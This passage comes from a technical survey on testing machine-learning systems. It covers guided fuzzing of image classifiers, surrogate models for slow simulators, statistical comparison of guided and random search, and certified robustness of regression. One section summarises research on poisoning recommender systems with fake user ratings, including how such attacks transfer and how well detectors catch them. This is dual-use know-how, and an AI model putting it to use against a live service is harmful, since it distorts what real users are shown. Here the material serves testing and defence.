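*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven coverage measures on four image datasets, with three ways of choosing the next image to mutate. The choice of measure had little effect on how much coverage the fuzzer reached or how much the model improved after retraining on the failures. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the failures found by a search for k-multisection coverage covered 75.8% of the sections. Those found by a search that rewarded distance from the centre of an image's class in the network's internal representation covered 79.8%. Because the second search covered more sections without being rewarded for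 it, the feedback is probably contributing little.

The average run took about two hours with the fastest measure and more than two days with the slowest.

The choice of image to mutate mattered more. A rule that favours recently mutated images found failures from only 7% of the starting images. Limiting each starting image to about 100 mutations raised this share to 78%. On CIFAR-100, retraining on the resulting failures made the model much more accurate on altered images it had not seen.

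Vekariya and colleagues did not include a search without coverage feedback, so their results cannot show whether it helps at all. Wen and colleagues partly addressed this question by adapting the five neural-network fuzzers to use the same mutations and budget as random selection. DeepHunter, which rewards neuron coverage, had an average failure rate of 3.2%, the same as random selection. TensorFuzz, which rewards internal activity unlike any seen before, reached 6.1%. On one sudoku system, none of the five fuzzers found a failure, while 1.4% of the mutants from random selection failed.

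In the BayesWarp experiments on ResNet18, too, the method with higher neuron coverage found fewer failures. NSGen activated 68% of the neurons and BayesWarp 55%, but BayesWarp found 29% more failures.

### Checking that the inputs are still valid

An invalid input is one that the system would never receive in use, such as a scribble that is not a digit. A valid input can still have the wrong label, for example if mutations have turned a 3 into a clear 8. Guided search could make such errors more common, because the strokes a classifier relies on are often the ones people rely on too. But guided search needs fewer mutations to cause a failure, so the input changes less from the original.

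In the XMutant experiments, the shorter search seems to have mattered more. Chen and colleagues showed ten participants images of altered digits that the classifier had misclassified. After 300 or more mutations, they recognised about 90% of the guided images as digits and saw the original digit in about 70%. Both percentages were lower for random search and fell as the number of mutations increased.

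About three in ten of the guided failures may therefore not have been real failures. Guided search still does better than random search after correcting for this. After 400 mutations, SmoothGrad had caused wrong answers for 94% of the digits, and 70% of that is 66%. Random search had caused wrong answers for 35%, which would fall to 25% if its mutations preserved labels at the same rate.

SelfOracle, an automatic check that rejects images unlike the training data, accepted about 95% of the guided digits, a more favourable result than the participants gave. Such a check can reject a scribble, but it will accept a 3 that has been changed into a clear 8.

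For the reviews, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It rated at least 89% of the altered reviews as meaningful and at least 75% as unchanged in sentiment. Random search preserved the sentiment slightly more often, but it had produced fewer failures, so the judge rated fewer of its reviews. The roads only had to stay within a square of a fixed size, without crossing themselves or ending where they started. Meeting these geometric rules does not show that a competent driver could have stayed on the road.

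BayesWarp counts any changed answer as a failure, without checking whether the new answer is wrong. Duan and colleagues afterwards used the image-recognition model CLIP to measure how similar each altered image was to its original. The similarity was at least 0.8 for 71% of BayesWarp's failures, compared with 32% to 58% for the other three tools. But an altered image can be very similar to the original and still show something different, since a 4 and a 9 may differ by one short stroke.

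Retraining gives some indirect evidence that most of the labels were still right. When Duan and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on 1,000 of the failures BayesWarp found, accuracy on ordinary test images rose for all six. For the three networks with published figures, the gain was 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. If most of the images had been mislabelled, accuracy would probably have fallen.

NSAI-Fuzz tries to prevent the problem by allowing only mutations that should keep the answer the same. In the arithmetic task, it replaces a handwritten symbol with another real example of the same symbol. In the sudoku task, it redraws digits or rearranges the board in ways that preserve the solution. It also limits the size of changes to brightness, contrast and noise. Every policy draws on the same mutations, so a guided search cannot make any kind of change that random selection could not. However,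 someone has to write these rules for each task, and the fuzzer cannot find failures outside them.

A size limit on pixel changes is easier to write but can exclude realistic conditions. Vekariya and colleagues set no such limit because fog, rain and motion blur can alter every pixel of a traffic sign that a driver could still read. But without a limit, the fog could become thick enough to hide the sign. A tester can instead ask people how severe each effect must be before they stop recognising the signs, and use their answers to limit its severity.

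The most direct check is to have people label a sample of guided and random failures, mixed with unaltered inputs, without telling them which is which. Their labels for the unaltered inputs show how often people disagree with the dataset's own labels, so the tester does not blame the mutations for that disagreement. The tester can then multiply each method's failure count by the share of its sampled failures that kept their original label, and compare the corrected counts.

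## Training a stand-in for a slow or closed system

The searches in the last section ran the target many times, and several used its gradients. A tester may be unable to do either if each run takes minutes or the system belongs to another company. The tester can instead run the target on a modest number of inputs, train a stand-in model to predict the results, and run the search on the stand-in.

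### Learning a smooth copy of a program

Researchers first trained stand-ins for ordinary software. A program has no useful gradient, because its behaviour jumps whenever a change in the input makes it take a different branch of the code. *NEUZZ* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2018) trained a neural network to predict which branches an input would reach, then used the network's gradients instead.

Their example is a program that calculates 3 to the power a + b and has a bug that appears only when the result is between 1 and 2. Random changes to a and b rarely produce such a result, and the program's output doesn't show when they are close. The slope of a smooth curve fitted to inputs on either side of that range shows which way to move a and b.

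NEUZZ works in five steps:

1. Run AFL, the predecessor of AFL++, for an hour. This produces about 2,000 inputs per program, with a record of the edges (jumps from one block of code to the next) that each input reaches.
2. Train a network that takes an input's bytes and gives every edge a value between 0 and 1.
3. Choose an edge that the current input does not reach, and compute the gradient of its value with respect to each byte.
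4. Raise and lower the bytes with the largest gradients, trying values from 0 to 255.
5. Run about a million of these mutants on the real program, add any that reach new edges to the training data, and retrain the network.

Dongdong She and colleagues tested NEUZZ and other fuzzers on ten programs. They reported that in 24 hours NEUZZ reached three times as many new edges as the others. It found 60 bugs, while the next best, AFL, found 29. The network's predictions were about 95% accurate on inputs outside its training data.

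### Why the results did not hold up

*Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller, 2023) retested NEUZZ on 23 programs, with 30 runs of 24 hours on each program. The full comparison of six fuzzers took more than 11 years of processor time. AFL reached more edges than NEUZZ on 20 of the 23 programs and triggered 274 distinct crashes, compared with 96 for NEUZZ. NEUZZ spends its first hour running AFL, so a tester would usually have done better to keep AFL running for the remaining 23 hours.

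The network had learned very little, despite its high accuracy. Each input reaches only a small share of the edges, so a model that always predicts "not reached" is nearly always right. On PCRE2, a library for matching text patterns, inputs reached 4.3% of the edges on average, so such a model would have been 95.7% accurate. The trained network was 96% accurate but identified only 3% of the edges that inputs reached. Nicolae and colleagues measured this on their own version of NEUZZ, which uses a network with the same structure.

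The method also has a flaw that better training would not fix. The search is meant to reach code that no input has reached, but the network has an output only for edges that some training input has already reached, so it cannot direct mutations toward new code. When Nicolae and colleagues aimed mutations at every edge in the network's output for libpng, an image library, none of those edges was new.

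Weak comparisons had hidden these problems. Later papers on the method left out AFL++ or ran it in a slow mode that restarts the program for every test. On four programs, this mode reduced AFL++'s coverage by 56% to 84%, but on three of them it reduced NEUZZ's by less than 10%. Even with the slow mode, Nicolae and colleagues could not reproduce NEUZZ's reported lead over AFL, so the mode does not fully explain that lead.

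They also built a repaired version of NEUZZ, called Neuzz++, which runs inside AFL++. It reached more edges than NEUZZ on 21 of the 23 programs, but on 16 of the 23 it increased the number of edges AFL++ reached by less than 0.5%.

If 2% of tests fail, a surrogate that always predicts a pass is 98% accurate but useless for finding failures. Testers should therefore judge a surrogate by how well it predicts the rare outcomes they are looking for.

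### Predicting some tests and running the rest

Surrogates are more useful when each run of the target is slow. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) studied network software and cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. One test took about half a minute on their aircraft autopilot and four and a half minutes on their network system.

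Each test gets a score that is positive for a pass and negative for a failure, and further from zero the clearer the result. The method predicts this score and runs only the tests whose verdict is in doubt:

1. Run an initial set of tests on the target.
2. Train seven surrogates of different types on 80% of the results. Measure each one's average error, e, on the other 20%, and use the surrogate with the smallest error.
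3. Generate a new test and predict its score.
4. If the whole range from the prediction minus e to the prediction plus e is on one side of zero, accept the predicted verdict and return to step 3.
5. Otherwise run the test on the target, add the result to the training data, and return to step 2.

If e is 2, a predicted score of 8 gives a range from 6 to 10, so the tester counts the test as a pass without running it. A predicted score of −1 gives a range from −3 to 1, which includes both passing and failing scores, so the tester runs the test.

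The seven types include Gaussian processes, random forests and a small neural network. No type is best for every system, and the best one for a given system can change as results accumulate, so the method chooses again after each retraining.

Jodat and colleagues checked the predicted verdicts on 12 test problems that run in under a second, so that they could run every test afterwards. Switching between surrogates gave the wrong verdict for 1.43% of tests, compared with 1.99% for the most accurate single surrogate. It also labelled at least a third more tests overall in the same time. The gain varied, and on one problem a random forest alone labelled slightly more tests, though with more errors.

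The range in step 4 can leave out failures, because e is an average error and many predictions are off by more than that. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 42% are, and a test with a predicted score just above e has roughly a one in five chance of being a failure. A tester who must not miss failures should use a wider range and accept more runs.

Jodat and colleagues used the labelled tests to learn simple rules for when a system fails. Across 16 requirements, the rules correctly predicted the outcomes of 83% of new tests. When they predicted a failure, they were right 72% of the time, compared with 57% for rules learned from random tests. One rule showed that the network system fails whenever three of its traffic classes together exceed 75% of their maximum. An expert confirmed that such failures come from overloading the network and reveal no fault in the design, so a tester can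 leave those inputs out.

### Driving simulations

A search may find few kinds of failure even if its tests are labelled correctly. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) compared a version of this method with running every test in a detailed driving simulator. They also tested their own method, SimFusion, which uses a simpler, faster simulator as the stand-in. SimFusion trains a model to predict whether the two simulators will agree on a test, and runs the detailed one when they may disagree.

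The table shows the average number of failures per search that the detailed simulator confirmed. The researchers grouped similar failures from all the methods into kinds, and the percentages show what share of those kinds each method found.

| Scenario | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a pedestrian | 76 (60%) | 164 (11%) | 247 (94%) |
| Another car cutting in | 129 (83%) | 88 (17%) | 177 (100%) |
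| Changing lanes on a highway | 16 (77%) | 37 (55%) | 44 (88%) |

In the braking scenario, the search found more than twice as many failures with the surrogate as without it (164 against 76), but far fewer kinds. The surrogate probably kept sending the search back to a few regions where it predicted failures. Fixing the faults behind the 164 similar failures may leave more faults in the system than fixing those behind the 76 varied ones.

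SimFusion's model predicts only whether two verdicts will match, which is easier than predicting how the car will behave, as the surrogate does. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports a similar benefit: predicting disagreements between simulators raised the number of valid failures by about 38% on average.

Collecting the training data also takes time. For the system used in the first two scenarios, SimFusion needed 7.4 hours of paired simulations before it could start. Spreading that time over all the searches raised the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for the surrogate when its own training time is included.

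### Drones and obstacles

In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) looked for ways to place two obstacles so that a drone would fly within 1.5 metres of one. They simulated 2,716 obstacle layouts around a single straight flight and trained a small network to predict the drone's closest approach. To test a different route, they shifted and rotated its main segment to line up with the training flight, so they could use the same network for every route.

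The search generated batches of random layouts and kept those with the smallest predicted distances. It then swapped in other layouts with predictions under 1.5 metres to make the set more varied, and ran the final set in the simulator. Of 900 simulated layouts, 375 (42%) brought the drone too close, compared with about 10% in the random training data.

The fourfold improvement doesn't count the simulations used to train the surrogate. If Shrinah and colleagues had run all 3,616 simulations on random layouts, a 10% success rate would have given them about 353 dangerous ones, almost as many as the guided search found. Training a surrogate is worthwhile when testers reuse it, as they could here for further routes. The two percentages also come from different flights, so part of the gap may be due to the routes rather than the guidance.

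### Imagining an episode step by step

Training an agent often produces data that can also be used to train a surrogate. Agents trained by reinforcement learning improve through trial and error over thousands of episodes, and the training program can log every one. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, used such logs to test agents that park a car, drive a car around a track and keep a simulated humanoid on its feet.

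Their surrogate is a world model, which predicts what happens next from the current state and the agent's action. Given a starting situation, it generates an imagined episode one step at a time. At each step, it estimates the chance that the episode ends there and the chance that such an ending would be a failure. The episode's score is

score = Σₜ P(ends at step t) × P(failure if it ends at step t)

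For example, suppose an episode has a 60% chance of ending at step 10 and a 40% chance of ending at step 20. If 20% of endings at step 10 are failures and 90% of endings at step 20 are, the episode's score is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48. DreamTest averages these scores over several imagined episodes.

Xu and colleagues then used each method to propose 50 tests that it predicted would fail, and ran them in the simulator. The table gives the average number of new failures for the best version of each approach.

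| Agent | DreamTest | Best other surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| Track driving | 12.2 | 6.8 |

Random testing found an average of 0.5 failures per 50 tests on the parking task, so the guidance helped. But even with DreamTest, more than half of the tests that the surrogate predicted would fail either passed or repeated a known failure.

Xu and colleagues also corrected two problems in earlier studies. First, the log records how the agent behaved at the time, and the finished agent may behave differently. When they reran 5,162 track-driving episodes with the finished agent, 10% of the verdicts changed. Second, searches that start from failures in the log may find the same failures again, so Xu and colleagues counted a failure only if its starting situation differed from every one in the log.

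### How a search exploits its surrogate's errors

A search picks the candidates with the highest predicted effects. A prediction can be high because the effect is large or because the surrogate has overestimated it, so overestimates are more common among the picked candidates than among candidates overall. This happens even if the surrogate's errors average zero.

Suppose a tester scores 1,000 modification sets for a recommender. Their true effects average 2% instability with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the surrogate's errors have the same standard deviation. The predictions then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41 points. If both follow bell curves, the highest of 1,000 predictions is typically about 3.24 standard deviations above the average:

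2 + 3.24 × 1.41 = 6.6%

Errors cause half the variance in the predictions, so about half of this set's predicted lead over the average is error, and its true effect is about 4.3%. The search still worked, because a random set averages only 2%, but a tester who reported the surrogate's figure would overstate the effect by about half.

Searching longer increases the overstatement. With a million candidates, the highest prediction would be about 8.9% and the true effect about 5.4%, so the gap grows from 2.3 to 3.4 points. A gradient search can overstate the effect even more, because it keeps changing a candidate to raise the predicted effect, even if that leads far from anything in the training data.

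The drone study shows errors growing in this way, though selection may not be the only cause. The typical error in predicted distance was 0.50 metres on random layouts held back from training. On the layouts the search chose, it was between 0.71 and 1.46 metres, depending on the route. Shrinah and colleagues attribute the increase to routes that pass the obstacles more than once, unlike the training flight. But the error also rose, to 0.71 metres, on the route that crosses the obstacle area only once, as it would if selection were a cause.

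### Checking predictions on the target

The remedy is to run the inputs the search finds on the target and retrain the surrogate on the results. *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) presents ARIsTEO, a tool that does this. It searches the surrogate until it finds a predicted failure, then runs that one test on the real model. If the test fails, the failure is real. If it passes, the surrogate was wrong about that input, so ARIsTEO adds the result to the training data, retrains the surrogate and searches again.

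Each false find thus corrects the surrogate error that produced it. Jodat and colleagues run the tests whose verdicts are uncertain, which improves the surrogate near the boundary between passing and failing. ARIsTEO runs the tests that look most promising, where a search exploits the surrogate's errors most.

On five public models, ARIsTEO found 24% more failures than S-Taliro, a standard tool that runs every test on the real model, and took 31% less time to find them. On a satellite model that takes about 84 minutes to simulate once, ARIsTEO found failures of all three requirements in about four hours each, which is enough time for only about three simulations. S-Taliro found none in four hours.

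Checking only the predicted failures misses damaging changes that the surrogate wrongly predicts are harmless, because the search discards them and never runs them on the target. Sorokin and colleagues looked for such cases by rerunning, in the detailed simulator, a sample of the tests that had passed in the simple one. In the braking scenario 20% of the rerun tests failed, and in the highway scenario 16% did.

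A tester can look for both kinds of error by dividing each round of target runs among three groups:

- the candidates with the highest predicted effects;
- candidates whose predictions are most uncertain;
- a few candidates chosen at random, whatever the surrogate predicts.

The random group gives an unbiased estimate of the surrogate's error over the whole set of candidates. The error on the top group shows how much the search is exploiting the surrogate's errors. If the top group's true effects keep falling well short of the predictions, the tester should retrain the surrogate more often or keep the search closer to the training data.

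A result from the target can also be an overestimate if the target is noisy. Shrinah and colleagues took 60 random layouts that had brought the drone too close in one simulation and simulated each three more times. The average distance was still under 1.5 metres for only 53. A recommender with retraining noise has the same problem, so a tester should retrain on the most damaging sets with new seeds and report only the new measurements.

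### Transfer to a closed recommender

When the target is closed, a tester may be able to check only a few of the changes found on the surrogate, or none. The method then depends on transfer, meaning how often those changes also work on the target. For recommenders, most of the evidence on transfer comes from research on data poisoning, in which fake users promote a chosen item. Researchers train a substitute recommender on the ratings they can see, choose fake ratings that work on the substitute, and add them to the target's training data.

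Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, first tested their attack with full knowledge of a matrix-factorisation recommender. They used influence functions to find the 400 real users who most affected predictions for the item they wanted to promote, then adjusted fake users' ratings to get the item onto those 400 users' recommendation lists. On a dataset of about 500,000 ratings from the review site Yelp, an average item appeared in the top ten for 0.15% of users before the attack. Adding fake users equal in number to 0.5% of the real ones raised this to 22.6%.

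Targeting influential users accounted for only a small part of that success. With 3% fake users, the item reached 54.3% of users when Fang and colleagues focused on the 400 most influential users, 53.2% when they used all users, and 49.2% when they used 400 chosen at random.

In a second test, the attacker could see only some of the ratings and did not know how many latent factors the target used. The attack worked better when the attacker could see more ratings, and a wrong guess about the number of factors made little difference. But in both tests the attacker knew that the target used matrix factorisation, so neither measured how well the attack transfers to a different kind of recommender.

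Other studies varied the target's design. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021), the substitute and the target were neural networks with different numbers of layers, and the fake users still noticeably promoted their items. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2020) tested larger differences. Fake users built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, had a marked effect on another autoencoder. The paper suggests that the shared structure is a reason.

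Attacks transfer less well when the substitute and the target differ more in design. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) describes an earlier attack that worked well on its matrix-factorisation substitute but gained much less on three other recommenders, two of which use graphs of users and items. The paper attributes this to the usual practice of relying on one fixed substitute, which ignores structural differences between the substitute and the target.

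An attacker can also attack a system without using a substitute's gradients. *Adversarial attacks on an oblivious recommender* (2019) uses zero-order optimisation, which estimates the direction of improvement by trying changes and comparing the results. This avoids the transfer problem but needs many trials on the target, which a slow or closed system may not allow.

### Detecting the fake users

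Fang and colleagues also tested a defence. They trained a classifier to recognise fake users from six features of their ratings, removed every user it flagged, and measured the attack's effect again. The table shows the share of real users whose top ten recommendations included the promoted item.

| Dataset | Fake users added | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | None | 0.15% | 0.10% |
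| Yelp | 0.5% | 22.6% | 4.7% |
| Yelp | 3% | 54.3% | 39.7% |
| Amazon music | None | 0.17% | 0.11% |
| Amazon music | 0.5% | 15.2% | 3.4% |
| Amazon music | 3% | 41.7% | 29.9% |

The detector removed most of the effect of a small attack but less than a third of that of a large one. It also removed a few real users. The test favoured the detector because Fang and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each attack, using 800 examples of that attack's fake users. A company facing an unfamiliar attack would have no such examples.

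### Using a substitute in a stability test

The poisoning results do not directly measure how well stability tests transfer between systems, because a change that promotes one item on several systems may disturb each system's other recommendations differently.

In the 2019 experiment, changes that badly damaged FunkSVD harmed Item-Item less than random changes did, although both had learned from the same ratings. A tester who used FunkSVD as a stand-in for an item-based recommender would probably have chosen the wrong changes.

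A company that licenses a closed recommender but owns the ratings can reduce this risk by training several types of substitute on its own data and checking which one's lists overlap most with the closed system's. Two systems can produce similar lists on the existing data and still respond differently to a change, so a better test is to make a few dozen random changes to the data, retrain both systems on each, and compare how far their lists move.

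The company can then search the best substitutes for damaging sets, retrain the closed system on the most damaging ones from each, and count how many cross the threshold there. If 12 of 40 do, the transfer rate is 30%. Those 12 sets cause real failures in the closed system, however imperfect the substitutes were.

To make this check, an outsider who can only use the finished website would have to add fake ratings to a live service, changing what real people see. That requires the owner's permission and, preferably, a separate copy of the system.

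## Comparing guided with random search and reading a null result

Building a surrogate takes time that a tester could spend on random trials. Whether it is worth building depends on how long a trial takes, how often guided and random trials find failures, and how many failures the tester wants to find.

### When a surrogate pays for itself

If a fraction p of trials succeed, a search needs 1/p trials on average to find its first damaging change. Let c be the cost of a trial, p_r and p_g the success rates of random and guided search, and B the cost of building the surrogate. Guidance pays for one find if

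B + c/p_g < c/p_r

Suppose each trial retrains a recommender for two minutes, and 10% of guided trials succeed compared with 1% of random ones. Random search needs 100 trials on average, or 200 minutes, and guided search needs ten, or 20 minutes. Guided search is therefore faster overall if the surrogate takes less than 180 minutes. If a trial takes one second, random search needs 100 seconds and guided search ten, so the surrogate must take less than 90 seconds.

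These limits grow in proportion to the number of damaging sets the tester wants to find. For ten sets, the tester can spend up to 30 hours on the surrogate if a trial takes two minutes, or up to 15 minutes if a trial takes one second.

Some guides also add time to every trial, and that time counts toward the guided search's c. The 2019 heuristics added so little to each retraining that they save time overall once their success rate is about a fortieth higher than random search's.

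The formula uses averages, but luck matters a great deal when successes are rare. At a 1% success rate, 100 random trials all fail 37% of the time. A tester with a deadline should therefore compare each method's chance of at least one success in the time available. If the tester has 200 minutes and the surrogate takes 120 to build, guided search has time for 40 trials and a 98.5% chance of at least one success, while random search has time for 100 trials and a 63% chance.

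The formula is too strict for a surrogate that learns from random runs of the target, because those runs can find failures too. If a tester spends the 180 minutes on 90 random retrainings to train a surrogate, there is already a 60% chance that at least one of them crosses the threshold.

Success rates can also change during a search. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation*, treat a fuzzer as a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state. They measure its performance by the long-run share of executions that trigger a bug. A short run may give a poor estimate of that share if the starting input still affects the results. This problem affects searches that mutate their earlier finds, but not the 2019 heuristics, which generate every modification set from scratch.

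### Matching the baseline

The random baseline should make the same type and number of changes as the guided search, with the same values and the same concentration on one film or user, so that the two searches differ only in how they choose what to change. The MovieLens baselines did not match the heuristics this closely.

A tester should also include a heuristic that takes little compute, such as choosing the users with the most ratings or the films with the fewest. There is no reason to build a surrogate that does no better than this heuristic.

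Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 papers on fuzzing and tried to reproduce results from eight. One of the eight presented DARWIN, a fuzzer that uses an evolutionary algorithm to decide how often to apply each type of mutation. Schloegel and colleagues replaced the evolved frequencies with random ones that changed at regular intervals, and found no statistically significant difference in how much code the two versions reached. Any advantage DARWIN has may therefore come from varying the frequencies rather than evolving them.

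Both searches should get the same total time, including the time to build the surrogate and collect its training data. In eight of the 150 papers, the fuzzers had unequal computing resources. Four of those papers did not count the new fuzzer's preprocessing time, and one compared fuzzers after equal numbers of executions, which favoured slow fuzzers. Manually tuning only the guided search can cause the same problem.

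The tester should tune both searches on data that isn't used to compare them, for example by choosing settings on last month's ratings and comparing the searches on this month's. Otherwise the guided search may perform better because its settings happen to suit the test data.

The measure of success should not favour either search. On a standard version of one program, FishFuzz, another of the eight fuzzers, reached 1.69% more code edges than AFL++. Its developers had measured a lead of 8.44% because they counted edges in a version with extra error-checking code, which only FishFuzz had treated as worth exploring. For the same reason, a tester should judge both searches by the target's outputs and never by the surrogate's predictions.

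Failure counts also need a check for duplicates. MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for excessive memory use, reported many more "unique" crashes than AFL on three programs, but Schloegel and colleagues traced MemLock's crashes to three bugs and AFL's to four. In a recommender, ten damaging modification sets may all exploit the same obscure film. The tester can fix the suspected cause and rerun all ten, and the sets that stop doing damage probably share it.

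### Repetitions and rates

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al., 2018) recommends repeating each search and comparing the results with a statistical test. It also recommends using several target programs with known bugs, running each search for at least 24 hours unless there is a reason for less, and plotting performance over time. The 24-hour minimum suits programs that run in milliseconds, but it allows only 720 trials for a recommender that takes two minutes to retrain.

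Three runs of each method are too few for the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of the results and is the test fuzzing researchers use most. Even if all three guided runs beat all three random ones, a complete separation in one direction or the other would happen by chance one time in ten. With five runs of each, it would happen less than 1% of the time. Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs of each method. They found that 63% of the papers they reviewed used no statistical test.

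If computing time is limited, *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) recommends more repetitions rather than longer runs. In its experiments, two fuzzers clearly beat a third after 10 repetitions but were level with it after 30. The choice of target programs also affected the rankings.

When every trial generates a new modification set, the tester can compare the numbers of successes directly. Suppose 10 of 100 guided trials and 1 of 100 random trials cross the threshold. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.01. If 2 of 20 guided trials and none of 20 random trials cross it, the success rates look similar to those in the larger test, but the p-value is about 0.5.

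The tester should report these rates as well as their ratio. One success in 100 random trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%. Even if the guided rate is exactly 10%, guided search could succeed anywhere from about twice to several hundred times as often as random search. The absolute rates also show how often an ordinary change does damage, which the developer can't learn from the ratio.

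### What a search that finds nothing can show

The largest effect a search finds is a lower bound on the worst case. If the most damaging of 100 tested modification sets removes the top film from 2% of users' lists, the worst possible set does at least that much damage and may do far more. A search that finds only effects below a 5% threshold therefore does not show that the system is stable.

A random search that finds nothing at least puts an upper limit on how common damaging changes are. If N random trials find none, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/N of all such changes are damaging. For 300 trials, which take ten hours at two minutes each, the limit is 1%. But there are 7.4 million ways to add a single rating to MovieLens 100k, so up to 74,000 of them could still be damaging.

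If a guided search finds nothing, the same calculation applies only to the kinds of sets the guide proposes. A poor surrogate may never propose the damaging sets, so the tester should also run some random trials.

To find out whether a search could have found a problem, the tester can run it on a system with a known weakness, just as fuzzers are tested on programs with known bugs. The tester could use an old version of the recommender that failed, or alter the current one so that it promotes films with a single rating. If the search misses the known weakness, its failure to find anything in the real system means little. If it finds the weakness in nine runs out of ten, it would probably find similar ones, though it could still miss other kinds.

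Sampling can also give a more formal guarantee for one item in a ranking. In *Local Stability of Rankings*, Campbell and Moskovitch (2026) look for a range of changes to an item's own data that rarely move it more than k places. They first estimate the range, then sample changes within it to check, with high probability, that only a small fraction move the item further than that. In their example, a fictitious university ranked first for computer science would drop to third with four fewer papers on computer systems, but to fourth only with 17 fewer, because the top three are close together and well ahead of the rest. The method treats the ranking formula as a black box, but it changes only the item's own data and allows a few exceptions, which a guided search might find.

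For a very small budget, a tester can check every possible change. Retraining the model after each single removal from MovieLens 100k would take 139 days and show whether any removal crosses the threshold, at least for one random seed. Larger budgets allow too many combinations to check, so a guarantee requires a mathematical proof.

### Proving how many records it takes

If a search finds 40 records whose removal reverses the sign of a coefficient, the smallest set that can reverse it has at most 40 records. To show that the conclusion is robust, a researcher needs a proof that no set below a certain size can reverse the sign, and linear regression is simple enough for such proofs.

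Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, allow the removal of part of a record, which makes the problem easier and gives a limit that also holds for whole records. Their approach is simplest for a line through the origin, whose slope has the same sign as Σxy. Take again the ten points at (1, −1) and two at (10, 1.2). Each nearby point contributes −1 to the sum and each distant one contributes 12, for a total of 14. The quickest way to reach zero is to remove one distant point entirely and a sixth of the other:

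14 − 12 − (12 / 6) = 0

Reversing the slope therefore requires deleting at least 1.17 points, so no single deletion is enough. Deleting both distant points does reverse it, so the minimum is two whole records.

With more variables, a record's contribution depends on the other coefficients, which change as records are removed. For any guess at those coefficients, a linear program (a standard method for optimising a sum under linear constraints) finds the smallest removal that makes the coefficient of interest zero. Moitra and Rohatgi's NetApprox tries many guesses and keeps the smallest removal it finds. The coefficients that give the true minimum may lie between its guesses, so the result is only an upper limit on that minimum.

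A second program divides all possible values of the other coefficients into regions and calculates the least that a person would have to remove in each. Because the regions cover every possibility, the smallest of these figures is a guaranteed lower limit. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of variables. Moitra and Rohatgi prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no exact method can avoid a steep increase of this kind.

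They tested the programs on house prices in 506 districts of Greater Boston, using two or three of the 13 explanatory variables at a time. In one regression, removing about 8% of the districts (38 to 40) eliminated the effect of zoning for large plots, and the lower limit on the number needed was 22.4. In another, greedy removal took out 90% of the districts and NetApprox took out 27%, against a lower limit of 8%. Across all 156 ordered pairs of variables, the upper and lower limits were within a factor of two of each other in 116 cases. Removing fewer than ten districts eliminated some effects, while others remained after more than half the districts were removed.

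NetApprox is slow on larger problems and does not always identify the right records. In the speed test by Huang, Burt and colleagues, it took about an hour, compared with 76 seconds for the best greedy method. On a sample of sparrow measurements, it correctly estimated that removing one bird would reverse a coefficient but did not identify which one.

### Certificates for larger regressions

A different method avoids the exponential cost. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, split the effect of removing k records into the first-order estimate and a correction for everything it ignores. Sorting the influence scores gives the largest possible first-order estimate. Their program ACRE then calculates a limit on the correction that holds for every set of k records:

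| largest true effect − largest first-order estimate | ≤ M₁M₂ / (1 − M₃)

M₁ and M₂ limit how far the removed records can shift the fit and how much they can change its sensitivity in the direction of interest. M₃ limits the share of the data's variation, in any direction, that the removed records can account for. As M₃ approaches 1, the bound becomes useless because the remaining records may no longer determine the fit. This situation causes masking, where a few distant points keep the fitted line from moving.

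Categories cause the same difficulty. If a dataset has only five records from one country, removing them leaves no information about that country. A second program, OHARE, therefore handles one set of categories separately. The table shows four of the 14 regressions that Rubinstein and Hopkins tested. The greedy method gives the smallest known set, and OHARE gives the certified minimum.

| Study | Records | Smallest known set | Certified minimum | Time | Memory |
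|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of countries' growth figures | 3,895 | 110 | 29 | 25 seconds | 3.8 GiB |
| Cash transfers, closest limits | 4,543 | 5 | 5 | 6 seconds | 1.8 GiB |
| Cash transfers, widest limits | 10,368 | 555 | 178 | 29 seconds | 6.6 GiB |
| Oregon health insurance, mental health | 21,601 | 118 | 31 | 7 minutes | 46 GiB |

The first study tested whether democracies publish more accurate growth figures than dictatorships. Removing 2.8% of its records reverses the conclusion, and OHARE proves that removing 0.7% cannot, so the smallest share that reverses it lies between these two figures. For the first cash-transfer regression, the upper and lower limits are equal, so the minimum is exactly five records.

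These certificates hold for any dataset, though the gap between the limits may be wide. Memory is the main constraint, because the program stores three tables with a row and a column for every record. Rubinstein and Hopkins put the practical maximum at about 30,000 records and 1,000 variables on one processor core with 64 GB of memory.

They also cover only the removal of records from least-squares regression, not added or altered ratings or the recommenders in the 2019 experiment. A developer who needs a guarantee for a more complex system may have to change how the system presents its results.

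### Rankings that are stable by design

The inflated top-k method of Liang and colleagues returns extra items when scores nearly tie. For a single near-tie at the cut-off, it adds the next item if the gap is less than ε/√2, where ε is the tolerance.

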